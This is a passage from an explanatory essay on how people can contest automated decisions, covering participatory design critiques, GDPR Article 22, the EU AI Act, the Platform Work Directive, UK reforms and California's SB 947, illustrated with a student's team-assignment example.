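| Practice | Checks after launch | Staff use appeals to look for wider faults |
| Practice | Reducing risks around the system | Staff and decision subjects learn what the software can't do |
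| Practice | Outside oversight | A regulator or charity inspects confidential parts |

The list shows that an appeals form is only one part of a contestable system. It also includes questions to settle before anyone builds the software: what people can contest, who can contest it, what kind of review they get and who is responsible for the decision.

Alfrink and colleagues call the framework preliminary, and nobody has shown that following it leads to better decisions. Yurrita and colleagues note that the framework was based on theory rather than evidence from people affected by decisions. Alfrink and others later used it to design a concept for a public system and to identify obstacles, such as limited staff and money. The interviews about holiday rentals support parts of the framework, such as collective challenges and clear responsibility, but they concerned an imaginary case.

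### Participation for show

Critics such as Mona Sloane and Abeba Birhane, each writing with colleagues, warn that organisations can use participation to make a decision look legitimate when the people consulted had no power to change it. Sloane and colleagues called this "participation-washing". Pandey and Saxena cite a survey of more than 80 papers in which most projects only consulted people.

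One study examines 22 documents about three American systems. One of them is software that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, has used since 2016 to score families when someone reports suspected child abuse or neglect. The county called community engagement a priority and reported six meetings. But the participants named in the documents were mostly officials, service providers and advocacy groups, and none were families the software might score.

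Detroit police signed a contract for facial recognition in 2017 without public input. Residents opposed the contract at council hearings in 2020, but the council renewed it. The following year, the council passed a law that requires a hearing and a vote before the police acquire new surveillance technology. The law exempts emergencies, which the police define.

Oakland, California, gives residents more power. Its council can't approve surveillance technology until it has considered a privacy commission's advice and found that the benefits outweigh the costs. But the commission consisted of nine volunteers and had no full-time staff, and a 2021 lawsuit accused the police and the city attorney of failing to give the commission documents.

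Pandey and Saxena conclude that official records tend to preserve mild suggestions and lose the strongest objections, especially the demand not to use a system. They chose the three cases to illustrate different problems, and official documents may leave out influence that people had in private, so the study can't show how often participation fails. Detroit's law, despite its faults, also exists because residents kept objecting. But of the three places, only Oakland made public advice a condition of approval from the start, which suggests that legal power matters more than the number of meetings.

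*Voices in the Loop* (Mushkani, 2026) maps 131 participatory AI projects around the world. People helped to define the problem in 85 of them and took part in governance in 72, but they helped to develop the model in only nine. That isn't necessarily a failing, since most people care more about a system's purpose than its code. The map includes only projects that gave people a documented way to influence decisions, so it can't show how often people are consulted without being given any influence.

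Defenders of participation reply that it can reveal harms while they are still easy to prevent. *Which Humans?* (2025) makes this argument and adds that a project should start from the problem without assuming that AI is the answer. This is hard to do if consultation begins after an organisation has bought the software. An organisation should therefore state before consulting people what it is willing to change, including whether it would drop the system. If it won't change anything, it would be more honest to inform people than to consult them. *The Right to AI* (2025) warns that people tire of repeated consultations that achieve nothing.

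It is harder to find participants who represent everyone affected. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* describes consultations with city staff, the ombudsman and civil society organisations about a benefits system, but claimants were not one of the groups consulted. Random selection would reduce the advantage of confident people with free time, but it can miss people in unusual circumstances. Suppose five of the 120 students on Ines's course care for a relative, and the lecturer picks 12 students at random to help write the rules. There is a 58% chance that none of the 12 is a carer. The lecturer could reserve places for students with particular needs, or ask the whole class what might make a team impossible for them.

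### Can a say beforehand replace requests afterwards?

Helping to write the rules does not replace being able to request changes later, because the two deal with different problems. A lecturer whose students helped to write the rules may still feel entitled to refuse all later requests.

| Problem | A say beforehand | A request afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Students think past grades shouldn't count | Can change the rule for everyone | The lecturer can reply that she followed the rule |
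| The record lists Ines as free on the wrong evening | Can't correct an error that hasn't happened yet | Can correct it |
| Ines looks after her father on Mondays | Helps only if somebody thinks of carers | Lets her explain |
| Many students want to work with a friend | Can let everyone name one partner | Helps those who find someone willing to swap |

The Allegheny system shows why reviewing single cases can't settle a dispute about aims. Pandey and Saxena cite research in which the software alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in how often the county investigated reports. Caseworkers reduced it to 9% by using their own judgement. But some families objected to the software treating poverty as a sign of danger, and caseworkers can't remove poverty from the formula by overruling individual scores.

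Agreeing to a rule also doesn't mean agreeing to every result. Even if Ines voted for shared free evenings, she has reason to object when the program gets hers wrong. A student who voted against the rule has even more reason to object to a mistake.

The argument from prior agreement is stronger for requests based on preference. If the class had a fair chance to allow swaps between friends and decided against it, the lecturer can reasonably refuse Ines's request to join team 9. The refusal then rests on her classmates' decision as well as the lecturer's convenience. The lecturer should still make exceptions for needs that the class didn't consider.

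Rules also stay in force after the people who wrote them have left. *Participatory AI* (2025) points out that AI systems continue to change through use, so nobody can design them just once. Next year's students will not have voted on this year's rules, and they may have different jobs, timetables and family duties. The lecturer could let the rules expire each year and give the new class a summary of past requests, with names removed, before it votes.

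## When does the law require that people can challenge an automated decision?

Ines's lecturer can decide whether to hear requests, but a bank that lets software refuse loans may be legally required to hear them. The EU, the UK and some American states require certain decision-makers to explain or review automated decisions. These rules mostly apply when software made all or most of the decision and the result matters a great deal to the person, so they cover almost no preference requests.

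*Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) traces the idea to a French law of 1978, which barred courts from judging a person's behaviour by automated processing alone. The EU adopted a general version in 1995. It is now Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018.

### The EU's general rule

Article 22 of the GDPR covers a decision that software makes alone and that has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. The EU regulators' guidelines treat it as a ban, so a company needs an exception before it can let software decide. An exception applies if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If the software uses sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity, the company must have explicit consent or show a substantial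 public interest.

Suppose a bank's software turns down a woman's loan application because it wrongly lists a bill she paid as unpaid. If the bank relies on the contract or consent exception, she can give her side, contest the decision and have a person look at her case. That person may be a bank employee, because Article 22 doesn't require an independent reviewer. If the reviewer upholds the refusal, she can complain to the national data protection regulator or go to court. If the bank relies on a law that authorises the decision, her rights depend on the safeguards in that law.

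She can also ask how the software reached its decision. The GDPR entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the EU's highest court ruled in February 2025 that this means the bank must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied. Three months later, an Austrian court gave a credit agency four weeks to provide such an explanation.

### Newer EU rules for AI and platform work

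Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on a "high-risk" AI system. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The high-risk list includes software that marks exams, monitors them for cheating, chooses job applicants or helps decide whom to dismiss. The organisation must explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions. The article doesn't entitle the person to a review, so she would have to use the explanation to appeal under another rule.

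The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for this right. Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes* reports that on 13 May 2026 the member states confirmed a compromise that changes the duties for high-risk systems and when they begin. It moves most of those duties to December 2027. An organisation could argue that nobody can use the right until the rules defining a high-risk system apply. Until then, a person judged by software without human help has a safer claim under the GDPR.

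The Platform Work Directive gives stronger rights to people who find work through apps, whether they are employees or self-employed. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, and the company must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. Workers can also ask for an explanation and a review of decisions that software made or supported, including decisions about pay and access to work. The company must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the company must correct it or, if that is impossible, pay compensation. It must also take steps to avoid similar decisions, if necessary by changing the software or ending its use.

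EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Workers generally cannot enforce a directive against a private company until their country has done this, so a courier in a country that missed the deadline may have to rely on the GDPR or existing national employment law.

### The UK, California and Colorado

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it in February 2026 with Articles 22A to 22D. Companies no longer need a contract, a law or consent to automate a significant decision, unless the decision involves sensitive data. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human review if asked. The change leaves people with much the same rights if they object, but removes a ban that protected them even if they didn't.

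California's SB 947, the No Robo Bosses Act, became law on 30 September 2026, according to CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026). SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026) explains that from 1 July 2027 an employer may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss anyone. An employer who relies primarily on one must have a person check its output against other evidence, such as personnel records, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use the output if the reviewer can't corroborate it or finds it misleading.

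The worker learns about the software only afterwards, when the employer must send a notice that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a person checked the output. The worker can then ask for a description of the data about him that the system used. SmarterArticles does not list an appeal among the employer's duties, so a worker who spots a mistake in the data has no guaranteed second review. He can't sue under the law either, because only the state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce it, with penalties of up to $500 per violation. An employer that unlawfully dismissed 50 people would risk only $25,000 in penalties if each dismissal counted as one violation.

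App drivers can't be sure that SB 947 protects them. A June analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Labor and Employment's *SB 947* (2026), lists deactivation alongside discipline and dismissal. A law firm's summary written after the legislature passed the bill, CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), mentions only discipline and dismissal.

California also has privacy rules on automated decisions, and the duties they impose begin on 1 January 2027. The rules apply to businesses above a certain size, so they don't cover public universities. They cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human judgement in decisions about loans, housing, education, work or healthcare. People can ask how a business used the technology and, in many cases, opt out of it. A business can avoid offering the opt-out by letting people appeal to a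 human reviewer who has the power to overturn the decision. The opt-out also has exceptions for hiring and assigning work, if the system works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, then postponed and revised it. The state published interim draft rules on 6 October 2026. In Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, a comment on the draft, graduate student Kerry Thornhill argues that telling a job applicant that the employer considered "employment information" gives her nothing to investigate. If the employer instead tells her that it recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can check whether the record is wrong. Thornhill also wants the rules to protect people from avoidable harm while they wait for a review, and to require a record of what the reviewer considered. The state has not adopted these proposals.

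### When is a decision "solely" automated?

Under the EU guidelines, human involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 only if it is meaningful and not "a token review". Suppose an employee spends an eight-hour day approving 400 dismissals that software has proposed. She has at most 72 seconds for each, so her approval shouldn't take the decisions outside Article 22. If she instead reads each worker's file, phones the manager and rejects some of the proposals, she has made the decisions herself. A worker who thinks she decided badly would then have to challenge the decision under employment law.

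A decision may still count as automated if people have the power to intervene but never use it. SmarterArticles cites a 2018 letter in which a lawyer for Amazon wrote that the company's system generated warnings and terminations "without input from supervisors". Amazon replied that supervisors could override the system. The company had dismissed about 300 full-time workers for inefficiency in just over a year at a Baltimore warehouse that employed about 2,500 people. To apply the legal test, a court would need to know how often supervisors reviewed these cases, what other information they considered and how often they disagreed with the system.

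Companies might also avoid the rule by dividing a decision between them. A credit agency could say that it only calculates scores, and a bank could say that its staff make the decisions. But in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's highest court held that a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply to a company that scores how likely students are to have cheated, if a university routinely follows its scores.

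Several newer laws also cover decisions that people make with help from software.

| Rule | Part that software plays |
|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | It decides alone, or a person only rubber-stamps the result |
| UK, Articles 22A to 22D | It decides without meaningful human involvement |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | The decision-maker bases the decision on its output, even if a person decides |
| Platform Work Directive | It makes or supports the decision |
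| SB 947 | The employer relies on it solely, which is unlawful, or primarily, which requires a check |
| California's privacy rules | It replaces or substantially replaces human judgement |

The broader tests suit most workplaces better, because employers can easily add a human reviewer at the end of the process, and these reviewers often defer to the software. But a test such as "primarily relies" can also lead to disputes. Suppose warehouse software shows that a packer is 20% below target, and his manager confirms this by looking at the same figures on another screen, without checking anything independently. If she instead asks his team and learns that a conveyor belt was broken that week, she has done what SB 947 seems meant to require.

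### When is an effect "significant"?

A decision has a legal effect if it changes someone's rights or status, for example by cancelling a contract or refusing a welfare benefit. A "similarly significant" effect is harder to define. The GDPR's introductory notes give two examples: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and recruitment by software without human intervention.

Effects can also build up. Suppose a shop worker earns $150 a shift. If scheduling software gives one of his Saturdays to a colleague, he loses $150 at most. If it rates him as unreliable and cuts him from five shifts a week to three, he loses $300 a week, or $15,600 a year. He would have a much stronger case for challenging the score used to set all those rotas than for challenging the loss of a single Saturday.

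Some laws avoid part of this uncertainty by listing the decisions they cover. California Assembly's *SB 947* names discipline and dismissal. It also quotes an existing state definition of high-risk systems, which uses the phrase "legal or similarly significant effect" and then lists fields such as housing, education, employment, credit and healthcare. Lists are easier to apply, but they don't help people with serious complaints about decisions that aren't listed.

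### Four decisions

The two tests give very different results for a project team, a failed exam, a weekend shift and a dismissal.

| Decision | GDPR and UK rules | AI Act explanation | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project team | Outside, because the effect is too small | Outside, because team formation isn't on the high-risk list | Outside |
| Failed exam | Covered if software decides alone and failing has serious consequences | Covered if software marked the exam and failing has serious consequences | Outside SB 947; the privacy rules may cover a large private college |
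| Weekend shift | Usually outside | Covered only if software assigns work by behaviour or personal traits and the effect is significant | Outside SB 947; the privacy rules cover assigning work, but employers may not have to offer an opt-out |
| Dismissal | Covered if there was no meaningful human involvement | Covered | SB 947 covers it from July 2027 if the employer relied solely or primarily on software |

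Ines therefore has no right under any of these laws to contest her place in team 14, whether she cites friendship, her father or the missing programmer. In the EU or the UK, she does have a right to have inaccurate data about her corrected. If she asks, the lecturer must change Wednesday to Thursday in her record, but doesn't have to form the teams again. If Ines had a disability that made team 14 unworkable, discrimination law might require an adjustment, whether or not the lecturer had used software.

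Whether failing an exam counts as significant depends largely on the consequences. Failing a weekly quiz probably doesn't, but a fail that ends a degree course almost certainly does. If an examiner reads the script properly before confirming the software's mark, the student loses her rights under Article 22. She may still have a right to an explanation under the AI Act, and most universities have an appeals procedure. None of the laws in the table helps a pupil in a Texas public school, who depends on the state's rescoring rules.

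The right to challenge a decision about a shift can depend heavily on the type of employer. A hospital nurse who loses a Saturday because of rota software has no right to a review under Article 22 if the head nurse actually adjusts the rota, and probably none if she doesn't. A courier who loses a Saturday through an app could ask for a review under the Platform Work Directive, because it covers access to work and includes decisions that software only supports. The courier also seems to have a stronger practical claim, because a nurse can talk to the person who signs the rota.

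Dismissal is the only one of the four that all these laws treat as serious, but they still leave wide gaps in protection. An EU employer can avoid Article 22 by having a manager review each case properly, though the worker can usually still challenge the dismissal under national employment law. Private employers in California can usually dismiss people without giving a reason. SB 947 requires a manager there who relies on a software score to find evidence to support it, but imposes no duties on one who ignores the software and acts on a hunch. Public employees in the United States may also have a constitutional right to a fair procedure, as the Houston teachers argued.

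### Trade secrets, fraud and repeated requests

Companies often say that explaining an automated decision would reveal a trade secret. The EU court ruled in February 2025 that a company can't refuse to explain on this ground alone. It must show the disputed information to a regulator or a court, which decides how much the person may see. This is a good compromise because the company doesn't have to publish its formula, but someone else judges whether the secret deserves protection. California's privacy rules, by contrast, let a business leave out trade secrets and details that would help people commit fraud.

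Preventing fraud can also justify the automated decision itself. Under the GDPR's introductory notes, a law may authorise automated decisions for purposes that include preventing fraud and tax evasion. But a company's claim that it suspects fraud isn't enough, and the Dutch regulator fined Uber partly over automatic suspensions for suspected fraud.

The GDPR also lets an organisation charge a reasonable fee or refuse to act if a request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive", especially because it is repetitive. The organisation has to prove that the request meets this test.

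In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for organisations to refuse requests for personal data. According to Mondaq's *Digital package on simplification GDPR and ePrivacy*, they could refuse people who abused their rights "for purposes other than the protection of their data", and would have to prove the abuse only to a "reasonable level". Under such a rule, a company might have refused a driver who wanted his data to fight a deactivation, because his main purpose would be to get his job back. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that the EU's data protection regulators thought the test should depend on abusive intention, because the GDPR protects other rights besides privacy.

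The Council of the EU, which represents the member states' governments, moved towards the regulators' view in its May draft, *Digital Omnibus* (2026). The draft lets an organisation refuse a request if it can demonstrate an abusive intention. Examples include sending large numbers of identical requests solely to cause harm, and offering to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. Repeated requests may point to abuse but don't prove it. An organisation could therefore refuse a person who sends 200 copies of one email and offers to stop for €500, but it should not be able to refuse a driver for asking again after a new complaint. The same test applies to complaints that people send to regulators.

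Some governments wanted organisations to need only "reasonable grounds to believe" that a request was excessive. The officials leading the talks replied in a June note, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), that this would weaken people's rights and didn't match recent court rulings. They also expected it to cause more disputes over refusals, when the change was meant to reduce work. They still included the wording in brackets for governments to discuss.

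### The argument over burden

The Commission's proposal would also have rewritten Article 22. The current text gives people a right not to be subject to automated decisions, with exceptions. The new text would have listed the conditions under which organisations may make them. It would also have addressed an old argument about when automation is "necessary" for a contract, by letting a bank automate a loan decision even if a person could have made it. On a strict reading of "necessary", automation might never qualify, because a bank could always pay staff to assess loans.

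EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a ban with limited exceptions into a permission. AK Europa's *Digital Omnibus Package* (2026), a position paper from Austria's chamber of labour, also described it as a move away from a general ban. The difference matters most to people who don't complain. Under a ban, the bank must find an exception before it uses the software. If Article 22 were only a right that people had to claim, the bank could automate first and then respond to anyone who objected.

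The Council's drafts kept the right. Business groups had hoped for more, and Svenskt Näringsliv, the Swedish business federation, wrote in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* that the package had taken a step in entirely the wrong direction. But an explanatory passage in the May draft still lets a company automate a decision that a person could make, though it should choose the least intrusive of any equally effective methods. That seems reasonable for a small online loan, as long as the applicant can easily reach a human reviewer. It is harder to accept for a dismissal, because an employer can nearly always spare an hour for someone to review the case properly first.

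None of this is law yet. Rijo (2026) reports in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* that the member states agreed their position on 21 October 2026. Negotiations can't begin until the European Parliament has adopted its own position. Until the two sides agree, the existing Article 22 applies.

Californians had a similar argument about paperwork. In October 2025 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, which would have required employers to tell workers in advance which systems they used to make decisions about them. He objected that it imposed "unfocused notification requirements" even for harmless tools. SB 947 dropped this duty. It passed the Senate by 28 votes to 10 and the Assembly by 53 to 14, according to its author's California Senate press release. Unions welcomed the law, but Danielle Ochs, an employers' lawyer, complained of "10 hoops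 you have to jump through per tool".

Dropping advance notice altogether went too far, although employers are right that it isn't needed for harmless tools, such as a spreadsheet that adds up hours. A worker who knows that software is counting his idle minutes can report a broken scanner the same day. If he finds out only after his dismissal, he has to reconstruct what happened months earlier, and the person who could confirm it may have left.

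Rejected job applicants may never find out that software assessed them, since most receive an email that gives no reasons. European data protection regulators plan to check recruitment practices in 2027, which could uncover unlawful automated rejections even if no applicant suspects them.
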